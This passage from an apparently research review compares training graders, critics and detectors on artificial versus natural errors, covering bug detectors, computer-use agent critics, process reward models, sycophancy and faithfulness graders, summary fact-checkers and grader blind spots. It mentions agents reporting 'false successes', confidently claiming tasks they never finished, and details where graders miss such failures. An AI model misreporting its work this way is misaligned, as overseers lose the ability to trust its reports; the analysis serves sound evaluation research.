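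Neither injected bugs nor real bugs were enough on their own. With only 626 real examples to train on, the variable detector classified every function as correct. Mixing the two sources in one training phase helped little, because injected bugs outnumbered real ones by more than 200 to one.

The last two rows isolate the effect of real bugs because both second phases had the same proportion of correct code. Making injected bugs rare mainly led the detector to flag less code, so precision rose but recall fell sharply. Using real bugs instead more than doubled recall for wrong variables and raised it sevenfold for wrong operators, with higher precision in both cases.

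The two-phase detector still missed 86% of the real variable bugs. It had lower recall than the detector trained on injected bugs alone because it issued far fewer warnings. To compare the detectors fairly, the researchers varied the warning threshold and averaged precision across recall levels. On this measure, the two-phase detector scored three to four times as high as the detectors trained on injected bugs alone or on the mixture.

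Training on a small number of real bugs can lower recall at first. As the researchers enlarged the second training set from zero, recall fell, then began to recover at 16% to 32% of the full set. For wrong variables, that is about 100 to 200 real bugs.

The team then scanned more than a thousand other software projects and inspected 100 random warnings for each type of bug. For wrong variables, 50 were bugs, 10 were poor but working code and 40 were false alarms. For wrong operators, only six were bugs and 80 were code quality issues, mostly comparisons written in an unconventional way. For function arguments in the wrong order, 17 were bugs and 80 were false alarms. This check measures only precision, because nobody knows how many bugs the detectors missed.

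These small models date from 2022, and a current language model may find such slips without special training. But the rarity of errors affects precision whichever model is used.

### Artificial errors compared with badly labelled natural ones

The second phase's success depended on real bugs with reliable labels, which came from the programmers' own fixes. Such labels are harder to get for agents that operate a computer. An agent can complete a task despite some pointless clicks, and when it fails, the step that caused the failure may be hard to find.

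Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, therefore made their negatives by rule. Their critic reads the user's task, the agent's earlier steps, a screenshot and the next action that the agent proposes, then judges whether that action is correct. They started from recorded steps that were correct and imitated four ways in which agents go wrong:

- **Failed operations.** The agent types before clicking on the text field, clicks again after a click that worked, or keeps scrolling at the end of a page.
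- **Poor recovery.** The agent lands on an unexpected screen and does anything other than go back.
- **Bad timing.** The agent stops before the task is complete, or carries on afterwards.
- **Wrong target.** The agent clicks on the wrong button or field.

This gave about 150,000 negatives to go with 160,000 correct actions. GPT-4o then wrote an explanation for each label. For the negatives, the prompt specified which error the rule had introduced.

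The team tested the critic on actions proposed by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that can read screenshots, for phones, websites and desktop computers. Human experts judged 738 of these actions. The errors are therefore natural failures, and they come from the same model the team trained as the critic.

One experiment compared two sources of negatives, using training sets that each had 50,000 correct actions and 50,000 negatives. In one set, the negatives were actions that GPT-4o had judged to be wrong.

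| Critic | Agreement with experts | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3% | 66.2% |
| Trained with negatives labelled by GPT-4o | 55.4% | 67.3% |
| Trained with negatives made by rule | 60.0% | 69.4% |

The artificial negatives did better than the natural ones, but the difference mainly reflects how the natural ones were labelled. On the same 738 actions, GPT-4o's judgments agreed with the experts' only 62.2% of the time. If it was about as unreliable on the training data, many of the actions it labelled as errors were acceptable. Wu and colleagues also attribute the natural negatives' poor result to noise. The experiment does not show how artificial errors would compare with natural ones labelled by people.

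The benefit over no training is also uncertain at this scale. The critic trained on artificial negatives outperformed the untrained critic by 1.8 percentage points, or 13 actions. It outperformed the critic trained on GPT-4o's labels by 34 actions.

Training on all the data, followed by reinforcement learning on the same examples, raised agreement with the experts to 68.0%, close to the 68.2% of OpenAI's GPT-5. This was almost ten points higher than training on the mistakes of the critic's own base model. The result contrasts with those for arithmetic and Sudoku, though this model is several times larger and judges a finished proposal instead of continuing its own work. The critic was also used to veto actions it considered wrong, after which the agent tried again. This raised one agent's success rate on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, from 29.2% to 31.0%.

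Several of the rules reproduce the situation as well as the mistake, which may explain the better transfer. For example, an extra scroll is an error only when the page can't move any further, and the rule inserts the scroll at that point. The labels still rest on assumptions, such as that going back is the only correct response to an unexpected screen. Another action might also rescue the task, but the rule marks it as wrong.

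In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected real failures instead. They had agents from four model families attempt tasks on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu Linux. Three people judged each run, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. This produced 1,019 labelled runs, 57% of them failures. The labelling took about 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per run.

Paying people to label a training set a hundred times larger was not feasible, so the team had several strong models judge other runs and kept only those on which nearly all the models agreed, about 85% of the total. The team then trained a 9-billion-parameter grader called OS-Shepherd on almost 100,000 examples from these runs. A second stage of training focused on false successes, runs in which the agent claims to have finished but has not. The table shows the results on the human-labelled runs, including a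 subset of 284 difficult ones.

| Test runs | Grader | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Before training | 98.9% | 59.9% | 79.4% |
| All | OS-Shepherd | 86.6% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| Difficult | Before training | 97.7% | 14.1% | 55.9% |
| Difficult | OS-Shepherd | 66.3% | 57.6% | 61.9% |

On the full set, the grader became much better at telling failures from successes. On the difficult runs, it mostly became stricter. It caught four times as many failures but also rejected a third of the successes, and the average rose by only six points.

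How the team chose its training runs may have contributed to this. Strong models tend to make mistakes on the same runs, so agreement among them does not guarantee a correct label. The filter also removes ambiguous runs, which are likely to include the subtle failures that matter most for training a grader.

Across the 27 models that Sun and colleagues tested as graders, accepting an incomplete task accounted for two thirds of all wrong verdicts. An artificial set should therefore include failures of this kind. The closest match among the *OS-Oracle* rules ends a task too early by adding a command to stop, whereas a real false success often comes with a confident account of work that the agent never completed. Sun and colleagues did not train a grader on artificial failures for comparison, and their results can't be compared with those of *OS-Oracle* because one critic judges single actions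 and the other judges whole runs.

### Errors that a program can prove

Labels can be more certain in formal logic, where a program can check whether a statement follows from earlier ones. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, use such checks to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately.

Suppose either the train or the bus is running today, but not both, and the train is running. The correct next step is that the bus is not running. The corruption method might change this to "the bus is running", as if the rule had allowed both. A program confirms that the new statement doesn't follow from the earlier ones, then recomputes all the later steps as though it were true. A later step in which someone takes the bus to work would then fit the false statement. A language model writes the correct and corrupted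 versions as ordinary prose about the same people and events. The method avoids the kind of contradiction that the tenfold rule left in the paracetamol answer.

Chi and Wang made 20,000 training examples with 11 types of error, then tested the trained process reward models on natural solutions. An ordinary language model wrote eight solutions to each reasoning problem, and the process reward model chose the one whose weakest step scored highest. Averaged over seven datasets, the trained Llama 3.1 8B chose a correct solution 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for the untrained version. For Qwen2.5 7B, training raised the figure from 56.7% to 61.5%. The best of the other trained scorers reached 57.5% for Llama and 61.0% for Qwen.

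A simpler method is to take the most common answer among the eight solutions. For Qwen, this was correct 54.0% of the time, so the process reward model was clearly better. The Llama comparison is unreliable because the paper gives an average of 57.4% for the most common answer, but its seven individual scores average 60.9%, which would beat the process reward model. At least one of the underlying figures must be wrong, because on one dataset the most common answer is reported to score higher than a perfect choice among the same eight solutions.

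The models were also tested on ProcessBench, which involves finding the first wrong step in mathematics solutions written by language models. Llama's average F1 score rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. The training data contained no mathematics, so some of what Llama learned evidently carried over. Part of this may have been skill at singling out a step, which the untrained model could hardly do. A score of 19.2 is still too low for a dependable grader.

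A step can be provably wrong without being a mistake that models tend to make. In 36% of the training examples, the error is a misreading of "one or the other, but not both", because the logic templates create many opportunities for it. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the errors in open-ended reasoning.

### Why some of these systems transferred better than others

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The papers on bug detectors and self-correction test one system on both injected and natural errors, and find that performance drops steeply on the natural ones. *OS-Oracle* and Chi and Wang compare a trained system with an untrained one on natural errors, and find a gain. The same system can show both results. One Sudoku solver recognised 94% of injected errors but only 8% of natural ones, yet the copy trained on correct solutions couldn't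 correct errors at all. The main *OS-Oracle* experiments include no test on new artificial errors, so its critic might show a large drop too. A developer needs to know the gain to decide whether to train on inserted errors, and the drop to judge how far a score on inserted errors overstates performance in use.

An error's location seems to matter more than its form. The two steepest drops followed random placement of errors that closely resembled natural ones. Contractors chose where to insert CriticGPT's bugs and had a critic screen out the obvious ones, while the *OS-Oracle* rules tie several errors to particular situations. These studies differ in too many other ways to settle the point. A cleaner experiment would apply the same injection rules to two training sets, placing errors at random steps in one and at steps where the model often fails in the other.

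Artificial errors also had an advantage wherever the natural examples had unreliable labels. The GPT-4o judgments in *OS-Oracle* were unreliable, and the ratings of critiques of unaltered code at OpenAI probably were too, since raters often disagreed. Only the bug detector comparison used natural errors with dependable labels. Training on 626 real bugs improved a detector that had already trained on 147,409 injected ones, and replacing those real bugs with more injected ones cut its recall by more than half.

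## Safety and faithfulness graders trained on artificial violations

Developers train graders to flag answers that are toxic, sycophantic (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) or unfaithful (making claims that a source document doesn't support). An experiment from May 2026 replaced the violations in a training set with artificial ones, kept the acceptable answers, and tested the resulting graders on the original test data. This is close to the matched comparison that the preference-model studies lack.

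### What a grader's score measures

A grader gives each answer a probability s of being a violation. Because it judges single answers, it needs a threshold for s above which it flags an answer. The usual training loss is −log s for a violation and −log(1 − s) for an acceptable answer.

Suppose that violations make up a share π of the training data and come from a distribution q, while acceptable answers come from p. The average loss is lowest when s equals the true probability that the answer is a violation, which gives

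log [s/(1 − s)] = log [q(y|x) / p(y|x)] + log [π/(1 − π)].

The first term on the right is the preference model's best score with its sign reversed, so it doesn't measure harm either. The second term replaces the arbitrary constant in that score and depends on how common violations were in training.

If half the training examples are violations, a score of 0.9 means the odds that an answer is a violation are 9 to 1. Where only 1% of answers are violations, the odds shrink by a factor of 99, to 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. The developer would have to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 to flag only answers that are more likely than not to be violations. This correction assumes that real violations resemble the ones in training. If the grader scores a real violation below most acceptable answers, any threshold low enough to flag it will also flag most acceptable answers.

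A grader that judges answers one at a time can also take more shortcuts. A preference model can't use anything the two copies in an edited pair share, but a grader can use any overall difference between the violations and the acceptable answers. If all the violations were about paracetamol and all the acceptable answers were about rice, the topic alone would reveal the label. The same is true if one model wrote the violations and another wrote the acceptable answers.

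### Replacing the original violations

Deshpande and colleagues trained graders for hallucination, sycophancy, unfaithfulness and toxicity, using two kinds of artificial violation. For the prompted kind, they told a model to misbehave, for example by writing an answer that the supplied document doesn't support. For the steered kind, they asked the open model OLMo-2-7B for a normal answer but changed its activations at every step:

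new activations = activations + λ × steering vector.

The simplest of the four methods for finding the vector subtracts the model's average activations on 128 acceptable examples from its average activations on 128 violations. The number λ sets the steering strength. Combining seven strengths with the four methods gave 28 steered sets for each concept.

Each artificial set replaced the violations in the original training data and contained the same number of them. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B to answer a question such as "Is the assistant response sycophantic?" and used the probability of "yes" as the response's score. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores above a randomly chosen acceptable answer. Chance is 0.5, and the measure doesn't depend on a threshold.

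| Concept | Original violations | Prompted | Best steered | Steered sets that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

No artificial set matched the original violations. The best steered set beat the prompted one on three of the four concepts, but it was chosen by its test score. Choosing by validation score would have left steering ahead on only two, because the hallucination grader chosen that way scored 0.988 on the test.

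Of the four test sets, only the unfaithfulness data, from RAGTruth, consist of natural model failures. Language models answered from supplied documents, and people marked the unsupported passages. The toxicity data are sentences from web pages, cut in two and scored by an automatic classifier. The hallucination and sycophancy data pair each question with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The "original" violations for those two concepts were themselves written to show the behaviour, and they score highly partly because the test set comes from the same source.

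On natural failures, graders trained on artificial violations instead of natural ones scored 0.15 lower when the violations came from prompting and 0.07 lower when they came from the best steering. Every grader in this comparison learned from 681 violations and the same 2,735 acceptable answers. Steering also beat prompting more reliably on unfaithfulness than on other failures. By the paper's count, only 41 of 136 steered sets beat prompting overall, and 31 of those wins were on unfaithfulness. Twelve of the 31 came from an extra 24 sets in which the team steered a single layer of the model.

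The size of the loss is hard to interpret, even with matched numbers. The original violations came from the same collection as the test answers, so graders trained on them had the advantage of familiar models and documents. OLMo wrote the steered violations, while other models wrote the acceptable answers, so a grader could have learned to recognise OLMo's style. Having OLMo write the acceptable answers too would test this. Length may explain some of steering's lead over prompting, because the prompt asked for about three sentences and the steered answers were generated without that instruction.

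The sycophancy results show what a lower AUROC can mean in practice. The reported scores fit a test set of 50 sycophantic and 50 acceptable answers. On that assumption, the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, convert into counts:

| Violations in training | Sycophantic answers caught | Acceptable answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Prompted | 47 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
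| Best steered | 46 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

The graders trained on artificial violations caught almost as many sycophantic answers but flagged more than half of the acceptable ones. A higher threshold would remove some of these false alarms, but the graders would then miss more sycophantic answers. Steering scored 0.042 higher than prompting, but the test set is so small that this difference is about the size of a single score's standard error.

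A developer who already has real violations may gain little from adding artificial ones. When steered answers supplemented the original violations instead of replacing them, even poor steered sets produced graders about as good as those trained on the original data alone. The real examples apparently kept the poor artificial ones from harming the grader, but adding artificial examples brought no reported improvement. The original sets each held hundreds of violations, so a developer with only a few dozen might see a larger effect.

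### Blatant and repetitive violations

Stronger steering made the violations more blatant and the answers less coherent. In seven of eight combinations of model and concept, it also made the answers more alike. Deshpande and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate samples of the steered answers from 1 to 5 for how strongly they showed each concept. An answer whose main claims contradicted the document, for instance, would earn a 5 for unfaithfulness. They measured coherence with a separate scoring model, and diversity by how much the answers repeated each other's phrasing.

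The next table shows how these measures correlated with the AUROC of the graders trained on each concept's 28 steered sets. The combined measures are harmonic means, which are low if any component is low.

| Concept | Blatancy | Coherence | Blatancy and coherence | Blatancy, coherence and diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −0.77 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Sycophancy | −0.41 | −0.69 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
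| Unfaithfulness | −0.57 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.27 |
| Toxicity | −0.79 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

For all four concepts, graders trained on more blatant violations performed worse, as the formula for the best score would predict. A natural unfaithful answer may be correct except for one unsupported date. If the training violations contradict the document in every sentence, that answer looks much more like the acceptable answers than like the violations. The toxicity data may be an extreme case, because any text in the top 40% of toxicity scores counted as toxic. Many of those texts are probably mild, and openly abusive training examples would represent them poorly.

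A grader trained on steered responses can perform badly. With one steering method, raising the strength from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered the hallucination grader's AUROC from 0.988 to 0.653. If that test set also had 50 answers of each kind, as the scores suggest, the grader trained at 0.7 flagged 49 of the 50 hallucinations and all 50 acceptable answers. Its F1 score was still 0.66 because F1 doesn't count acceptable answers that are correctly left unflagged.

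These correlations don't establish that blatancy itself makes graders worse. Strength changes blatancy, coherence and diversity together, and the experiment never varied one while holding the others fixed. Less coherent answers, for example, could train a grader to detect broken text. The evidence for diversity is even weaker because the paper gives no correlation for diversity alone. Adding diversity to the combined measure clearly helped for unfaithfulness and toxicity but hardly at all for hallucination and sycophancy.

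Deshpande and colleagues recommend tuning the strength to maximise the three-part measure. Coherence alone predicted grader performance better for three concepts, but for sycophancy the most coherent sets produced the worst graders. Higher scores on the three-part measure were associated with better graders for every concept, and in the single-layer experiment its correlation with AUROC was above 0.6. A developer could use the measure to discard poor sets with little effort, then test the remaining ones on real violations.

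### Earlier work on unfaithful summaries

Summarisation researchers faced the same problem years earlier. Their detectors are obsolete, but they tested several kinds of artificial error on real model-written sentences.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a detector called FactCC on about a million rule-made examples. They made violations from news article sentences by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or by adding or removing "not". The acceptable examples were the original sentences and paraphrases made by translating a sentence into another language and back. They also duplicated and deleted random words in both kinds of example so that this noise would not reveal the label.

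FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 sentences from ten summarisation models. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies on supported and unsupported sentences, so guessing gives 50%. The same base model scored about 52% when trained on two large datasets from related tasks. Edits of the right kind of text were evidently more useful than examples from a different task. Most of FactCC's remaining mistakes involved failures of common sense, which Kryściński and colleagues found easy for people to spot but hard to write as rules.

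Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, tested such edits on news summaries from CNN/Daily Mail, which stay close to the article's wording, and from XSum, which compress a BBC article into one sentence and are much freer. To get more natural errors, they also had a paraphrasing model rewrite a correct summary and took its tenth-best attempt, which was more likely to contain a mistake than its first. The table shows the best balanced accuracy any of their detectors reached on real summaries.

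| Training data | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based edits | 76.7% | 53.6% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| 2,000 XSum summaries labelled by people | 55.9% | 78.7% |

Detectors trained on either kind of artificial error scored above 90% on new errors of the same kind but did little better than guessing on XSum. Testing only on such artificial errors would not have revealed this problem.

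A manual count of error types suggests one reason. About 60% of the errors in XSum summaries added information that the article didn't contain, while CNN/Daily Mail models mostly garbled what the article said. One such summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. Swapping one name for another imitates neither kind of error well. Goyal and Durrett conclude that artificial edits don't reflect the mistakes that summarisation models make.

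On XSum, the acceptable examples may have been as much of a problem as the corrupted ones. The corruption method treated the dataset's reference summaries as correct, but an earlier study had found unsupported content in about three quarters of them. As a result, invented details appeared in the detector's training data mainly in examples labeled "acceptable". Better edits alone would not have fixed this mislabeling. The same problem arose in the cold-remedy example, where a natural failure scored well because it also appeared among the clean answers.

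Real errors from one setting can be less useful for training a detector than artificial errors from the setting where it will be used. In the last row of the table, training on two thousand labelled summaries worked better on XSum than training on tens of thousands of artificial ones, but the resulting detector did much worse than the rule-based one on CNN/Daily Mail.

The human annotators had also highlighted the unsupported words. When a detector learned only from whole-sentence labels, its accuracy on XSum fell from 78.7% to 65.6%. Rule-based edits provide the same word-level information automatically, because the program can record which word it changed. But this information couldn't make up for training on the wrong kinds of error, and the detector that used it scored 51.2% on XSum after training on edits.

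### Changing the evidence instead of the claim

*MiniCheck* (2024) kept the claim fixed and changed the document. Suppose the claim is that a clinic opens on Saturdays. GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the claim only together, such as "The clinic keeps the same hours as the pharmacy next door" and "The pharmacy opens on Saturdays". It then writes a document containing both facts, which supports the claim, and a second document that leaves one of them out and so doesn't support it.

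Because the same claim appears with both labels, the detector can't infer the label from the claim's wording and has to read the document. The omission also makes the violation subtle, since the second document still discusses the clinic and its hours. GPT-4 checked that the remaining facts did not support the claim. To make the documents more realistic, a second procedure started with human-written documents, used GPT-4 to summarise a passage, and removed one sentence of the passage at a time.

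The test combined ten datasets with human labels. Models had written the claims in nearly all of them, and nobody had inserted errors. The cleanest comparison starts from AlignScore, an existing detector already trained on 4.7 million examples. Further training on 14,000 artificial examples raised its average balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 72.7%. It improved on six of the ten datasets, most on CNN/Daily Mail summaries (from 52.4% to 63.7%), and lost at most one point on each of the other four.

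A larger version reached 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3% at the time, but its training data also included 21,000 examples from a human-written dataset. All these scores used a fixed threshold of 0.5, whereas earlier studies often tuned the threshold for each dataset. The fixed threshold makes the results more relevant to a developer who has no labelled violations from a new setting.

Training on model-made violations did help detectors catch natural ones, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from changing the document. *MiniCheck* also used a model that wrote much better examples than FactCC's rules did, and it started from stronger detectors. It didn't train a detector on an equal number of natural errors, which were scarce outside test sets. The newer unfaithfulness result from the steering experiment does include natural violations, which kept a clear advantage over artificial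 ones.

### Matching the style of genuine answers

If blatant or oddly written violations make poor training data, a developer can try to make them sound like ordinary answers. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) had a language model describe the style of genuine replies, including length and tone, in three sets of conversations. They added these descriptions to the prompt for writing hallucinated replies. A model wrote three candidates for each type of error and picked the one that best combined hallucination with plausibility.

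The resulting hallucinations were on average 7% to 12% closer to the genuine replies than hallucinations written without the style descriptions, according to three measures of text distance. Style matching raised the F1 score from 0.824 to 0.867 when the detector was tested on a different set of conversations, but lowered it from 0.867 to 0.846 when a different model had written the test hallucinations. Combining hallucinations from several models raised the latter score to 0.878, perhaps because the detector could then no longer identify hallucinations by a single model's habits.

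These scores are less impressive than they look. Each dataset held three hallucinations for every genuine reply. If the test sets kept that ratio, a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.86. The test hallucinations were all artificial, so the experiment doesn't test whether style matching helps detect natural ones.

Xie and colleagues' most useful experiment tested the detector on types of error missing from its training data. They used three types: nonsensical replies, irrelevant content and inconsistent entities, such as the wrong film or person. They removed one type at a time from training and tested the detector on it. In the first set of conversations, the score for nonsensical replies stayed at 0.932, but the score for inconsistent entities fell from 0.858 to 0.451. In the other two sets, the entity score fell by 0.13 and 0.18. A grader can apparently recognise an irrelevant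 or meaningless reply without having trained on that type. The detector depended much more on training examples to catch a wrong name in an otherwise normal reply, which is closer to the failures that matter in safety work.

### A measured drop in medical images

*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) studied models that sharpen low-quality brain scans and sometimes invent anatomy. After experts failed to tell artificial errors from ordinary output, the study measured how much detection performance dropped from artificial to real errors. The evidence comes from image restoration rather than language models, but the training problem is the same.

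The researchers created errors with a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in many small steps. They pushed each step away from the correct result in one to three small patches, while what the model had learned about normal scans kept the image plausible. Some errors contradicted the low-quality scan, but others were consistent with it, which makes them harder to detect without the true image. When two experts tried to separate the altered images from ordinary reconstructions, they were right 50.5% of the time.

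The team trained a detector only on this artificial dataset. The detector took the sharpened image and the low-quality scan as input and predicted whether the sharpened image contained invented structure. The team then tested it on 300 images that they had labelled by hand, all produced by three other restoration models.

| Test images | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial errors that contradict the scan | 0.91 | 0.95 |
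| Artificial errors consistent with the scan | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Real outputs | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The detector still worked on real errors, where its score of 0.73 was well above chance. That score is 0.18 lower than on the easier type of artificial error but only 0.04 lower than on the harder type, so an average over both types would be a poor guide to real performance. Some of the drop may come from new restoration models or wrong labels, not from the errors being real. The real images came from different restoration models, and their labels may be unreliable because two experts who marked the invented regions in 50 images agreed poorly (Cohen's kappa was 0.30).

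F1 fell more than AUROC, from 0.76 on the harder artificial errors to 0.63 on real outputs. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the threshold and on the share of images with errors. The detector ranked real images almost as well as the harder artificial ones, so much of the extra drop in F1 may come from a threshold poorly suited to real outputs or from a different share of faulty images. A few hundred labelled real outputs would be enough to check the threshold, even if they were too few to train the detector.

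## Testing graders on corrupted and clean answers

Developers usually test a grader on a clean answer and a degraded copy, then record whether the verdict changes. This measures the grader's sensitivity to one known change.

### What catches and misses show

A grader that judges the two answers separately can flag only the bad one, only the good one, both or neither. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) counted all four outcomes. They took 500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with grading criteria written by clinicians, and chose one criterion for each conversation. Mistral-7B wrote one answer to meet the criterion and another to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B then judged each answer on its own, which gave 493 usable pairs.

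| Verdict on the answer meant to pass | Verdict on the answer meant to fail | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | 186 (37.7%) |
| Pass | Pass | 107 (21.7%) |
| Fail | Fail | 112 (22.7%) |
| Fail | Pass | 88 (17.8%) |

Only the first row is correct. The grader rejected 298 of the 493 bad answers, so a test of only bad answers would have shown 60% recall. But it also rejected 200 of the good answers, or 41%, so it could have caught many of the bad ones without understanding the criterion.

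Some of the apparent grading errors may come from faulty pairs. Mistral-7B, a small model, may not always have written an answer that met the clinician's criterion. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but acknowledge that faulty answers and ambiguous criteria could have contributed. The 88 reversed pairs would be a good place to look for wrong labels. The grader is also small and dated, so the 37.7% doesn't show what current models can do.

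A second experiment kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as intended for 16.8% of answers by the model Gemma and 32.2% of answers by Llama. This result is harder to interpret because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. If one criterion requires the chatbot to recommend a drug and the other requires it to advise against the drug, an answer that never mentions the drug fails both. The grader returned "fail" both times for 82.4% of Gemma's answers.

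A corrupted answer that a grader passes is usually more informative than one it rejects. Suppose a grader passes an answer edited to say "Take 10,000 mg" of paracetamol, and someone has checked that the edit makes the answer dangerous. This shows that the grader in its present setup can pass a dangerous dose, so there is little reason to trust it with a subtler case, such as a user who already takes a cold remedy containing paracetamol. If the grader rejects the answer, it may have reacted only to the odd number or to a contradiction with the rest of the text.

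How much a miss matters depends on the edit. A grader that tolerates two shuffled sentences may still be good at finding unsafe advice.

### How much the test gives away

In use, a grader normally has one answer and no indication of where an error might be. A side-by-side test adds a second answer, and the difference between the two shows where to look. If two paracetamol answers differ only in "1,000 mg" and "10,000 mg", the grader only has to decide which dose is more plausible. Given just one of those answers, it would first have to single out the dose from everything else that could be wrong.

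Scoring the answers separately removes this hint, but the test can still overstate how well the grader detects corrupted answers. If any drop in score counts as a detection, then a drop from 9 to 8 out of 10 counts, even though an answer that scores 8 might still pass the developer's cut-off.

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) compared these arrangements using an early and widely cited test suite. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 prompts and then damaged its answers in 22 ways, such as replacing a fact, breaking a requested format or using the wrong formula. Students checked every altered answer. The final set has 1,884 damaged answers and 516 harmless variants. The most useful variants are paraphrases that keep all the facts. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, as the grader, reacted to each kind of change.

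| What the grader received | Writing errors | Factual errors | Instruction errors | Reasoning errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, with a request to explain the score | 43% | 46% | 43% | 75% | 29% |
| One answer, with a named quality and a scoring guide | 14% | 24% | 23% | 63% | 3% |
| Both answers, with a named quality and rules | 36% | 58% | 39% | 68% | 28% |
| One answer, with the original as a reference | 74% | 89% | 51% | 96% | 37% |

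Seeing both answers helped with factual errors but not with the other types, so side-by-side grading isn't always easier in practice. The reference helped much more. It tells the grader which text is correct, and a developer rarely has a correct answer to hand when a real user asks a question. (The bottom row also uses a stricter measure, since anything below full marks counts as a reaction.)

When given one answer and asked for an explanation, the grader reacted to 43% of writing errors but also to 29% of harmless changes. Llama-3-70B, given the reference answer, caught 95% to 99% of the damaged answers in every group. But it gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless variants, so it was marking down almost everything.

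Some misses came from the scoring. The graders occasionally noticed and described the mistake in their explanation but left the score unchanged. The scoring guide also allowed only scores from 1 to 3, and a scale from 1 to 5 improved detection slightly. These models are now more than two years old, so their scores are out of date, but a developer can still make the same mistakes when designing a test.

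More recent graders did much better when told where to look. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 mathematics solutions in which every step was correct, taken from PRM800K, a public dataset in which people labelled each step. A language model then replaced one step near the middle of each solution with a plausible step that didn't follow from the one before.

In the easier task, the grader received the solution up to and including the changed step and had to decide whether that step followed. In the harder task, it received the whole solution and had to find the error. The researchers also ran both tasks on the unaltered solutions.

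| Grader | Told where to look: errors caught | Correct steps flagged | Whole solution: errors detected | Exact step found | Correct solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

Most of the planted errors were easy to spot. In the easier task, 79.8% of them were caught by all three graders. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest catch rate there, but it also flagged nearly three times as many correct steps as the others.

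The whole-solution task is closer to normal use. GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 82.7% to 89.3% on this task, but that is not clear evidence of better performance, because it also flagged more than half of the correct solutions. It named the right step in only 57.6% of the altered ones. This task also contains hints. The researchers left the later steps unchanged, so those steps still follow from the original line and may contradict the planted one. After a natural mistake, by contrast, a model usually builds on the wrong result.

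Catch rates also depended on the type of edit. In the easier task, o4-mini caught 93% to 95% of edits that swapped a number or an operator, but 81% of 37 moderate rewrites. It did best on lines with many mathematical symbols, which it could check against the earlier steps. Mittal and Arike acknowledge that surface cues may reveal some of the planted steps.

Missing steps were harder to notice than false ones. The researchers deleted up to 70% of the middle steps and asked graders to score completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the graders still gave average scores between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it had the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. This reference score also came from a model, but the gap suggests that a solution can read smoothly enough to hide large omissions. An answer about leftover rice that leaves out the warning about toxins poses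 the same difficulty, since nothing in it is false.

### Order, language and small samples

In side-by-side tests, some graders favour whichever answer comes first. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) therefore showed its grader, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, every pair in both orders. It used five fixed rules to damage reference answers in four languages by cutting off the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names or repeating sentences.

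| Language | Chose the original | Same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% |

A developer might reasonably count a pair as solved only if the grader picks the original in both orders. The grader made the same choice in both orders for 63% of the English pairs and 48% of the Swahili pairs, so it solved at most that many. Accuracy as usually calculated counts a pair as half correct when the grader's choice changes with the order.

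The differences between languages are less certain because the 200 verdicts in each row come from only ten reference answers per language. The rules may also damage answers unequally. The rule that removes names looks partly for capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have, and the rule that changes numbers has no effect on an answer without numbers. Ballı's check for unchanged copies would be useful here. KC notes that the suite leaves out subtle factual errors and fluent fabrications.

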